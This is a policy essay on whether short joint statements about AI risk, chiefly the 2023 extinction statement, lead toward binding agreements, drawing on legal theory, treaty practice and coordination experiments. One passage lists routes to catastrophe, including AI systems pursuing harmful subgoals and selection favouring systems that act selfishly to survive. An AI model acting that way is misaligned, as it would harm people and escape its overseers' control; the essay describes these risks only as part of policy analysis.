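# Do minimal consensus statements on AI risk help or hinder later binding agreement?

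## What is a minimal consensus statement, and what should it lead to?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of release. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (computing's best-known prize) for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

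A minimal consensus statement is a short joint text that names a danger or goal and deliberately leaves out causes, remedies or both, so that people who disagree about the missing parts can all sign it. Scientists, companies and governments have issued many such statements about AI. People disagree about whether these statements help bring about binding rules or become a substitute for them.

The longer list of names under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reaches well beyond computer science. It includes a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the musician Grimes. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where they also noted that no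 leader of Meta had signed. (At least two Meta employees appear further down the list.)

The organisers explained in a preamble why the statement was so short. They wrote that people found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct text might make this easier. They also wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took these risks seriously, so that everyone would know it, know that others knew it, and so on. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. For that purpose, who signs matters more than the argument, and every extra clause gives somebody a reason not to sign.

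Hendrycks said he did not want a menu of 30 possible interventions because it would dilute the message. With a longer text, he told *Fortune*, "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it.

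They had a recent example of how detail can put off potential signatories. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk and more than a thousand others signed, but few people from the leading labs did. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The one-sentence statement hardly has more nuance, as Meyer pointed out, but it doesn't call for a pause, and Altman signed it.

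The comparison is suggestive, but it is far from a clean experiment. Hinton had left Google in the meantime and felt freer to speak. The shorter text also did not keep every name from the longer one, since Musk was missing from it at its release. Meyer suspected that the company heads liked the statement because it did not limit their future options. That suspicion is compatible with Hendrycks's account, because a text that imposes no duties is as easy to sign for people who want to look worried as for people who sincerely are.

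### What the sentence leaves out

The most obvious gap is how extinction would come about. The organisers had answers to hand. Shortly before the release, the Center had published a discussion of Bengio's views, which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle summarised in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Bengio described four routes:

- a malicious person instructs an AI system to do harm;
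- its designers specify a goal badly, and the system acts on a mistaken reading of it;
- the system adopts subgoals that serve its assigned goal at too great a cost;
- something like evolutionary pressure favours systems that behave selfishly in order to survive.

According to Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, Hendrycks had his own list, which included AI-designed bioweapons. The one-sentence statement included nothing from that list.

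The statement also does not specify how likely extinction is, and the signers disagreed widely about this. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed it but wrote two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the sentence as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously without panicking. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. Krueger, who had thought of the format, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, a later interview. The Center for AI Safety now publishes the same sentence under a blunter heading, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which would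 make the word "extinction" harder for a signer to miss.

Schneier and Krueger may not have agreed on anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people can agree on a result while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Schneier and Krueger seem to have fallen short of even that, because they read the sentence differently.

The statement also doesn't say when the risk might arise. Three critics whom Schneier quotes, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, supposed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. They may have been right, but nobody could tell from the statement.

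Signatories also differed on what to do. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Bengio wanted to temporarily forbid AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world, which would probably have restricted the companies' plans much more than a licence. Both men signed the same sentence within days of publishing these views. It leaves open who would pay for the research or the inspections, and who would bear the losses from products that never reach the market.

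### Thin and thick texts

We can roughly measure how thin or thick a text is by counting how many of five points it settles: the danger, the remedy, who must act, by when, and who checks compliance. The 2023 statement is thin because it settles few of these.

| Point | What a thick text would contain | What the 2023 statement contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | The harm to prevent | Extinction from AI | 1 |
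| Remedy | Particular actions | "Mitigating", by unstated means | 0 |
| Who must act | Named people, companies or states | Nobody; the priority is "global" | 0 |
| By when | A deadline or period | Nothing | 0 |
| Who checks | A body that verifies compliance | Nothing | 0 |

The single mark is a little generous, given that Schneier signed without believing in the danger. The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war could justify half a mark under the remedy, because it gives some idea of how much effort the signers had in mind, but they interpreted it differently. Hendrycks, in the Center for AI Safety press release, called for the same level of effort that the world had put into the risks of nuclear war. Schneier thought of what governments spend on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar".

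By the same measure, the pause letter of March 2023 scores four out of five. It named dangers, a remedy (stop training), an addressee (all AI labs) and a time (immediately, for at least six months), but no body to check compliance. The measure is crude because it weights the five points equally, and in practice the lack of such a body may matter more than a vague deadline.

Thickness is also different from legal force, since a thick statement like the pause letter can be non-binding and a thin treaty can bind dozens of states.

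### Three kinds of text

Expert statements such as the Center's come from private individuals, so they don't bind any state or company, whatever they contain. Their influence depends on the reputation of the people who sign them.

Governments' declarations carry more authority because the signers have the power to act on them, but most are soft law, meaning declarations, principles and pledges that states adopt without legal obligation. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* says that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations rather than creating binding duties, and gives the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development as an example. Some declarations are binding despite the name, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty. Others may become binding later. The Universal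 Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when it was adopted in 1948, but its provisions may have since acquired some as customary law, the body of rules that states come to accept through long practice. A declaration can therefore become binding without a new agreement, although this route is slow and uncertain.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. To protect the ozone layer, governments adopted a framework, the Vienna Convention, in 1985, and in 1987 added the Montreal Protocol, which set specific obligations on the substances that destroy ozone. Like an expert statement, a framework convention leaves the hard questions open, but it places legal duties on its parties and usually gives them a forum and a procedure for returning to those questions.

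Accounts of these texts use four terms from treaty law. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, *signature* of a treaty that also requires ratification shows that a government is willing to continue the process and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not yet commit it to the terms. *Ratification* is the later act by which a state consents to be bound, after it has had time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. *Entry into force* is when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have consented, often once a fixed number have done so. A *protocol* here means a later treaty, made under a framework convention, that contains the detailed duties.

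These steps can take a long time. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (a separate treaty from the ozone convention) codifies the rules for treaties. States concluded it in 1969 and Britain ratified it in June 1971, but it did not enter into force until January 1980 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). The absence of a treaty three years after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning failed.

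### What would count as a later agreement

If thin statements help, they should eventually lead to a concrete agreement, meaning a treaty, law or enforceable commitment that specifies what named parties must do. Examples include a treaty that limits the training of certain AI systems, or a domestic law that requires developers to obtain a licence, like the one Altman supported. A company's commitment counts if an outsider can enforce it, for instance through a contract, a regulator or a court. Even a detailed pledge does not count if the company may drop it when a competitor pulls ahead.

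Some results matter even though they fall short of this standard. Krueger spent six months helping to set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, which Mattila describes as one of the first government bodies devoted to studying the risks of advanced AI and advising officials on them. Such an institute may well make later rules easier to write, but it is not an agreement, because study and advice impose no duty on AI companies.

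Another test of an agreement is what political scientists call depth, or how far it makes its parties act differently from how they would have acted without it. Suppose ten governments sign a treaty requiring a safety test that every developer already runs. The treaty names parties, has a deadline and is binding, but it changes almost nothing. A minimal statement that led to such a treaty would have achieved little.

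### Why the question is hard to answer

Counting the laws that followed each statement is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because growing alarm tends to produce statements and laws at the same time, and the laws might have come without the statements. In May 2023, before the Center published its sentence, Altman had already asked the US Senate to regulate AI, and he, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss it. The European Union was already working on its first AI law. The Center released the statement to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden where, as DW reported, AI regulation was on the agenda. We therefore cannot credit the statement with a European or American law just because the law took effect afterwards.

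The historical record is also lopsided, because people remember the warnings that preceded a famous treaty and forget most of the others. A list of well-known statements will therefore make statements look more effective than they are. A few failures are remembered. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier. But nobody has a full list of the short joint warnings that were forgotten, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

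A less obvious bias works in the opposite direction, making thin texts look less useful than they are. Organisers resort to thin texts when disagreement is deep, because people who already agree on a remedy can write it down. Thin texts will therefore cluster around the hardest problems, few of which end in strong treaties whatever anyone signs. So the fact that few strong treaties follow thin texts does not by itself show that thin texts hinder agreement.

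Whether a minimal statement helped depends on what would have happened if the same people had signed something else at the same time, or nothing. The Center could have added one modest duty to its statement, such as reporting large training runs to a government. It could also have published separate letters for separate camps, each with its own remedy, or published nothing and let the pause letter stand alone. If Altman and Hassabis would have refused any text with a duty in it, the realistic alternative was a more demanding letter without them, or no letter, and the statement looks like a gain. If they would have accepted one duty under pressure, the Center missed a chance to secure it. Neither man signed the pause letter, which hints that they would have refused, but six months without training is a lot to ask, and Altman's public support for licences suggests that he might have signed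 something smaller.

No one can observe what would have happened without the May 2023 statement, but some evidence is stronger than the fact that an agreement came after a statement. Negotiators might cite an earlier statement or copy its wording into a draft, or an official who opposed a rule might change position and give the statement as the reason. Comparing similar problems also helps. If governments began with similarly minimal statements on two such problems but reached agreements of very different depth, something other than how minimal the statements were must explain the difference.

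## Can people agree soundly without agreeing on causes or remedies?

Judges on the same court often reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the verdict still binds the parties. Cass Sunstein built a theory of law around this kind of agreement, and writers on AI policy have since used it to defend cooperation between people with very different fears. How far the theory supports a minimal consensus statement depends on what the signers have agreed on.

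### Agreeing on the case but not on the theory

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in a legal dispute reach a result. They look for an outcome they can all accept and a fairly narrow reason for it, and they offer no broader explanation than the case needs. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a city may fine a man for a speech against its mayor. One thinks free speech matters because democracy needs it, another thinks people have a right to express themselves, and the third distrusts officials who decide what others may hear. They may never settle that disagreement, but they can all rule that a city may not fine people for criticising its officials. Citizens can also support the same policy for different reasons. In one of Sunstein's examples, people support protecting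 endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because they worry about ecosystems, or because a rare plant might contain a useful drug.

Sunstein regards such agreements as an important source of social stability. No judge has told the losing side that its whole view of life is false, so it has less reason to turn against the court. The agreements also let people show respect by not challenging each other's deepest commitments unnecessarily. And they leave room for moral change, because later judges can extend or drop a narrow ruling fairly easily. A court that had adopted a complete theory of equality in 1900 would have built the prejudices of 1900 into it.

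He extended the idea from law to democratic discussion in his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*. The lectures open with John Stuart Mill's observation that people who differ about the ultimate standard of right and wrong often agree on secondary ends.

Sunstein admits that this way of agreeing can go wrong. People with different theories may share a prejudice and so agree on an unjust result. Judges who avoid theory may also treat similar cases differently without noticing, since they would need a principle covering both cases to see the inconsistency. He also accepts that people sometimes have to argue about fundamentals, more often in politics than in court.

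### Agreeing on the principle but not on the cases

Sunstein also described the reverse pattern, in which people agree on a principle but disagree about particular cases. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference work, quotes his examples: people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. He calls such agreements incompletely specified, and finds them in constitutional provisions and in the standards regulators apply. They allow people to accept a general aspiration before they are clear about what it means, but they can also hide how deeply people disagree about actual cases.

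(Sunstein sometimes uses "incompletely theorized" for both patterns, as he did in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007). It is clearer to keep that label for agreement on particulars.)

The 2023 extinction statement is an incompletely specified agreement, because its signers accepted a priority but disagreed about what it required. The many AI ethics codes that call only for "responsible" development are also incompletely specified. Sunstein's argument is hard to use in defense of such texts, because most of the benefits he describes come from settling a case, which these texts don't do.

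The extinction statement provides less stability than the ruling on the mayor's critic. The ruling settled who won and what the city may no longer do, but the statement left Altman and Bengio's whole argument about licences and bans unresolved. The statement does better at preserving mutual respect, since nobody had to renounce a belief to sign it. It leaves room for change, perhaps too much, because a text without particulars is compatible with any later policy, including none. Judges also have to decide the case before them, while the signers of an open letter can put off the hard questions indefinitely.

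Moving down to particulars helps when people disagree more about theory than about what to do, as the three judges did, but in AI policy people often disagree about what to do. The pause letter of March 2023 was closer to Sunstein's model than the extinction statement was, because it named one definite act that people could support for different reasons. But the people at the leading labs who stayed away from it didn't want to pause, whatever the reason given.

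Defenders of thin statements can answer with Sunstein's later work. In the 2007 essay he argued that agreements on abstractions, such as freedom of speech and equality under the law, are crucial to making a constitution. Drafters who insisted on resolving every future case first would never finish. By analogy, people could agree now that AI risk is a priority and work out the particulars afterwards.

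The analogy is good, but people who write constitutions usually also set up courts to decide the cases the text leaves open. The Center for AI Safety set up no such body. Even courts may not be enough. Yavar Bathaee (2007), in a comment also titled *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that the approach is unworkable where judges feel only weakly bound by precedent, because each later court must then impose its own theory. He wanted courts to define their rulings precisely from the start. Precedent is weaker in diplomacy than in any court, since a new president can ignore what the last one affirmed at a summit. The constitutional analogy therefore supports a framework convention, which has regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, much more strongly than an open letter.

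In early 2023 people still disputed whether extinction from AI was a respectable worry. The extinction statement arguably went some way towards settling that question, as Hendrycks had hoped, because hundreds of prominent people signed it. But Schneier's doubts show that the signers weren't unanimous even on this point.

### What two presidents agreed about nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping came closer to Sunstein's model when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake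 Sullivan* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, identified the statement as the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's.

The two governments gave no joint reason for the nuclear sentence, and they didn't need one. An American official might fear that a faulty sensor could start a war, while a Chinese official might care more that only the political leadership commands such weapons. Either concern leads to the same rule. These motives are guesses, but the agreement would hold even if they were wrong. On the five points used to judge how thick a text is, the nuclear sentence does much better than the extinction statement. It contains a remedy, human control, and makes clear that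 the two governments must act. The danger is easy to infer. A standing duty hardly needs a deadline, but the lack of anyone to check compliance does matter.

| | Nuclear sentence, 2024 | Extinction statement, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties share | A rule about one decision | A priority |
| What they leave open | Why the rule is right | What the priority requires |
| Who would break it | A government that let AI decide on nuclear use | Hard to say |

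The last row shows the practical difference. If China handed its launch decisions to a machine, American diplomats could cite the sentence and say China had broken its word. Nobody could say the same of a company that signed the extinction statement and then trained a larger model, because the company could reply that the model was part of its safety work.

Even so, the nuclear sentence is somewhat vague. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports the Biden administration's position that a human should stay "in the loop" both for informing and for executing decisions on nuclear use. The sentence agreed with Xi covers only the decision itself. An AI system could apparently still judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to say yes or no. "Particular" is a matter of degree, and Sunstein himself writes of relative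 particulars.

The agreement was clear, but it also had little depth, because it concerned something that neither side wanted to do. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control "a good place to start". The presidents were much less definite about things that their armed forces did want to do. In the next sentence of the readout, they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

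Later talks between Xi and Donald Trump followed a similar pattern. In September 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*). The two governments would probably disagree widely about what counts as misuse. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

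The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the same week, suggests how little general outlook the two sides shared. That they could still agree on a rule for their armed forces supports Sunstein's view. But the new rule is wider than the one from Lima, because it covers military decisions in general, and weaker, because "involved" requires less than "control". A clerk who forwards a target list is involved in the decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described the understanding as covering *major* military decisions, which would be narrower, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

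### Borrowing the idea for AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), two years before the extinction statement. Researchers seemed to be splitting into a camp working on near-term problems, such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, and a camp working on long-term dangers from far more capable systems. Stix and Maas thought that the split was fuzzy and that people exaggerated it, but they worried that believing in it could make it real, and that policymakers who saw the field quarrelling might treat its members as rival interest groups.

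Stix and Maas traced the split to disagreements among researchers over how much uncertainty to tolerate before acting and what counted as evidence, including whether failures in today's systems help predict those of much more powerful ones. Researchers also disagreed about whether policies written now would still matter once the technology had changed. Stix and Maas thought doubts on this point were overblown. They argued that surveillance, automation and military AI would become more disruptive as the technology improved, so early rules could keep their value for longer than sceptics assumed.

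An incompletely theorized agreement makes sense, in their view, under two conditions. The underlying disagreement must be relatively intractable, either because no answer is in sight or because people lack the time to work through it. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to address. They suggested four areas where this might be true:

- Norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some researchers fear criminals and disinformation, while others fear the open development of very advanced systems.
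- International rules on military AI, on which activists and lawyers with both sorts of concern had already worked together for years.
- Protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation, because a society that can't tell what is true will handle any danger badly.
- Limits on systems that let authorities steer what people see and think. One camp would oppose these as surveillance and manipulation, and the other because they might let one generation fix its values in place for good.

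They also proposed joint research on questions such as whether companies fix a biased product after public criticism and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. They expected that a united field would confuse the public less and could bring policymakers proposals that would not go out of date with the next technical advance.

Stix and Maas drew on history for evidence that unity matters. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s continued to largely agree on concrete policy goals, and in their account this helped prepare the ground for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to influence policy. Two or three selected cases can't establish a rule, but the missile case fits Sunstein's theory well because the scientists had united behind a policy.

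Stix and Maas's list of four areas is less convincing. Most of its entries are topics rather than specific rules, and two people can both care about disinformation while one wants platforms to delete it and the other considers deletion censorship. To show that an incompletely theorized agreement was available, Stix and Maas would have needed to identify a specific rule that both camps accepted.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements can be brittle. People who have never discussed why they agree don't know where their agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly when a new question comes up. The agreements are also stopgaps, and if the camps hurry to agree on policy X, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Stix and Maas added that their recommendation assumed AI issues were urgent and the debates intractable, and that others might deny both.

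Stix and Maas's last warning applies most directly to minimal consensus statements. In a sloppy agreement, people may settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", rather than a policy, such as a certification scheme that requires AI products to pass specified safety tests. Stix and Maas called this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people would find it harder to argue openly about principles they officially agreed on and would still have no policy. Critics had already made a similar complaint about AI ethics codes, which they said gave an appearance of agreement and masked real tensions over what the principles required. Stix and Maas proposed tying every such agreement to concrete policy goals.

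*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) brought a summary of the proposal to a wider readership a few months later. The 2023 extinction statement did not follow the proposal's advice. It wasn't tied to any policy, and it named the danger that mattered most to the long-term camp, so it did little to bring the two camps together. But a certification scheme wouldn't have helped the statement's organisers achieve their aim.

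### Do the signers know that they disagree?

Sunstein's idea is closely related to an older one, the philosopher John Rawls's *overlapping consensus*, in which people with incompatible religious or moral doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. Stix and Maas mention an earlier proposal to use overlapping consensus as the basis for global cooperation on AI policy across cultures.

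Rawls and Sunstein give nearly opposite advice. Sunstein wants people who are stuck to turn to a particular case, while Rawls thought that deep conflicts call for more abstraction. Rawls therefore seems to offer more support for a text that states only a general priority, but he set a high standard for an overlapping consensus. The principles must be worked out well enough to order a society's basic institutions, and people must hold them on moral grounds, so that they would keep to them even if they became strong enough to get their own way. Rawls called an arrangement that lasts only while it suits both sides a mere *modus vivendi*. It is hard to tell whether the extinction statement was an overlapping consensus or a *modus vivendi* for the company heads who signed it, because it has never required them to give anything up.

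When diplomats use *constructive ambiguity*, they choose words that each side can read in its own way, and both sides know it. The standard example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted in November 1967 after Israel had captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel concluded that it could keep some of the land, stressing that the text says "territories" and not "the territories". Arab governments read the phrase as meaning all of the land, and could point to the French version, which includes the definite article.

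This ambiguity had mixed results. Egypt and Israel based their 1979 peace treaty on the resolution, and the treaty set out exactly where the border would run and when Israeli troops would leave. People still argue over the same phrase as it applies to the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The vague wording gave negotiators a text to start from, but it took a war in 1973, a change in Egypt's alliances and heavy American pressure to reach a definite treaty, and only on one front.

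Egyptian and Israeli diplomats at least knew what they disagreed about and could bargain over it. Schneier found out only after signing that he had read the extinction statement differently from its organisers. If Altman and Bengio each knew that the other had a different remedy in mind, the statement worked for them roughly as constructive ambiguity does. For signers in Schneier's position it was closer to a misunderstanding, and people can't negotiate over a difference they haven't noticed. The organisers could have reduced this problem without lengthening the statement by publishing, next to each name, a line on how the signer understood it and what they wanted done. Some readers would have found the result embarrassing, but it would have shown the signers' positions to anyone who later tried to draft a rule.

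## How could a thin statement make binding agreement more likely?

A text that settles almost nothing can still change what people do next. Worried readers may learn that others share their concern. Signatories may agree to meet again and write something more definite. Critics may quote a government's own words back at it, and lawyers may later copy those words into a treaty. All of this has happened, though mostly with texts much more detailed than the 2023 extinction statement.

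### Finding out who else is worried

In a 1972 survey, 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area favoured it. In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) cites this as an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which people badly misjudge what others think. AI researchers may have been in a similar position before 2023 if the Center for AI Safety's organisers were right that many of them were worried and found it hard to say so.

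Chwe studies coordination problems, where each person wants to join in only if enough others do. In 1977 the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread, and major riots followed. Later governments quietly shrank the loaves and mixed in cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice that their own loaf had changed, but they couldn't tell how many other people had noticed, so the change wasn't common knowledge the way a price rise is.

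A small model shows how a public statement could help. Suppose that a researcher who speaks up always suffers a harm *c*, through ridicule or lost funding, but gains a benefit *b* only if enough colleagues speak up too. If she thinks the chance of that is *p*, her expected benefit is *p* × *b*, so speaking up is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*.

Suppose she would lose 2 units by speaking up and gain 10 if it worked, so that she needs a chance of success above 20 per cent. At least two of her five colleagues must join her. If she thinks each would speak up with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that two or more will do so is 1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴), or about 8 per cent, so she keeps quiet. Her colleagues may be just as worried, but they make the same calculation, and everyone takes the silence as a sign that nobody else cares.

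Now all six sign a public statement. She raises her estimate for each colleague to 60 per cent, and the chance that at least two will speak up rises to about 91 per cent, so she speaks up too.

A confidential survey would have helped less. If a pollster had told her privately that her colleagues were worried, she still wouldn't have known whether they knew the same about her, and she might have expected them to stay silent. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports an experiment on this difference. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when they heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker than when a messenger told each partner separately.

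Acting is harder than speaking up, because people must also agree on what to do. Suppose a government is deciding whether to regulate its AI companies. Regulation costs it 4 units in lost business and brings 10 units in safety if enough other governments adopt the same rule, so regulating is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 40 per cent. A joint statement has convinced it that there is a 90 per cent chance the others will do something. But the statement names no remedy, and the others seem equally likely to choose licences, a pause or inspections. Whichever it picks, the chance that enough others will adopt the same rule is only 30 per cent, so it waits.

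| Decision | Chance needed | Chance of being joined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak up, before the statement | 20% | 8% | Silence |
| Speak up, after the statement | 20% | 91% | Speaks |
| Regulate, three possible remedies | 40% | 30% | Waits |
| Regulate, two possible remedies | 40% | 45% | Acts |
| Regulate, one agreed remedy | 40% | 90% | Acts |

The numbers are invented, but whatever numbers are used, each extra remedy on the list lowers the chance that others will pick the same one. Chwe mentions that many Ghanaians would like a common indigenous national language but disagree about which one. The table also suggests that a statement can be useful without containing a complete plan, since ruling out one remedy would have been enough in this example.

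The model doesn't hold if governments would rather leave regulation to others. Suppose the government gets the full benefit of 10 from other countries' rules whether or not it adopts its own. It then gains 10 by staying out and 6 by joining, so no estimate of *p* would persuade it to join. This is a free-rider problem, and Chwe says better information doesn't solve it. People have to change the incentives, for instance by punishing those who stay out. He adds that getting people to take part in the punishing is usually another coordination problem, so public statements may become useful again at that stage.

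Common knowledge also requires people to know how others understand a message. Schneier signed the extinction statement although he wasn't worried about extinction, so readers could misread his signature. Signers who suspect that others understand the statement differently can't rely on the list of names as much as the model assumes.

### An experiment with non-binding pledges

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested whether non-binding communication helps people reach a costly common goal. They divided 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of six. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, its members had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything.

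A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from every player. In the rest, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. The students then chose their own payments. In half the groups of each kind, they also announced how much they planned to pay, once after the third round and again after the seventh. They knew these pledges were not binding.

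A player in an equal group would end up with €17 on average if nobody paid anything more, and with a certain €20 if everyone paid €2 a round. So paying made sense only for players who expected the others to pay too, as in Chwe's coordination problems.

| Groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

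Players largely kept their word. Groups whose players started out equal pledged an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30. Where players started out unequal, success depended heavily on whether the rich ones contributed early. Rich players paid an average of €3.17 in the fourth round in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed.

The direction of the result is encouraging, but the experiment had only 40 groups. The rise from two successes to six has a one-sided p-value of 0.085, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. Across the equal and unequal groups together, 7 out of 20 succeeded without pledges and 13 out of 20 succeeded with them, with a p-value of about 0.06. Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe the earlier evidence on whether pledges increase cooperation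 as inconclusive.

The game is also a poor model of a thin statement. The experimenters had already told the players what the danger was, what would prevent it, how much was needed and by when, and the players could see everyone's payments after each round. They lacked only knowledge of what the others intended to contribute, and they gave each other that information as amounts in euros. Tavoni and colleagues warn against applying the results too directly to climate change, where nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Nobody knows this for AI either, and the signers of the extinction statement did not even agree on what they would be contributing.

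A later experiment comes closer. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players facing a similar collective loss could tell each other how they felt and how they thought things were going. Groups did better when they could do this. The messages encouraged cooperative players to keep investing when their group had fallen behind, but genuine free riders ignored them. If the same is true of AI, a thin statement may keep sympathetic governments and companies from giving up, but it will do little to influence those that other countries most need to restrain.

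### Agreeing to meet again

Signatories to a statement can leave the remedy open and still decide who will work on it. They might set a date for another meeting, appoint a scientific panel or pay for a secretariat. Such a mandate commits nobody to a result, but it gives supporters of a treaty a place to start.

The legal scholar John Setear developed a theory of why repeated meetings help in *An Iterative Perspective on Treaties* (1996) and restated it in *Treaties, Custom, Iteration, and Public Choice* (2005). He assumes that states often face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He argues that they do better if they cooperate gradually over a series of clearly defined rounds and everyone knows what counts as cooperation in each. Treaty law already works this way, because a government takes on more duties at each step from negotiation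 to signature to entry into force. Many treaties add further rounds by requiring regular meetings.

Suppose two countries want to scrap 100 missiles each. If they agree to do it all at once and one of them cheats, the other is 100 missiles behind. If they scrap ten a year and inspect each other's sites, the honest country can stop after losing ten, and the cheat gains a small advantage but loses the other's nine remaining years of cuts. The arrangement works best if neither side knows when it will end, because a country that knows it is in the last round has little to lose by cheating.

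Setear contrasts treaties with customary law, which he thinks is badly suited to this kind of cooperation. Customary law has no distinct rounds, its rules may be vague, and it is often unclear whether a state has consented. The extinction statement makes consent clear, since the signers' names are public. But it set no date for a second round, and it was too vague for anyone to tell who had cooperated in the first.

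Thomas Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, explains how a mandate helps in practice. Before governments can negotiate, they have to decide who will take part and which issues to discuss. Somebody also has to invite the delegates, prepare the documents and translate the discussions. An existing organisation makes all this easier, and a mandate agreed under its usual procedures gives the new talks legitimacy.

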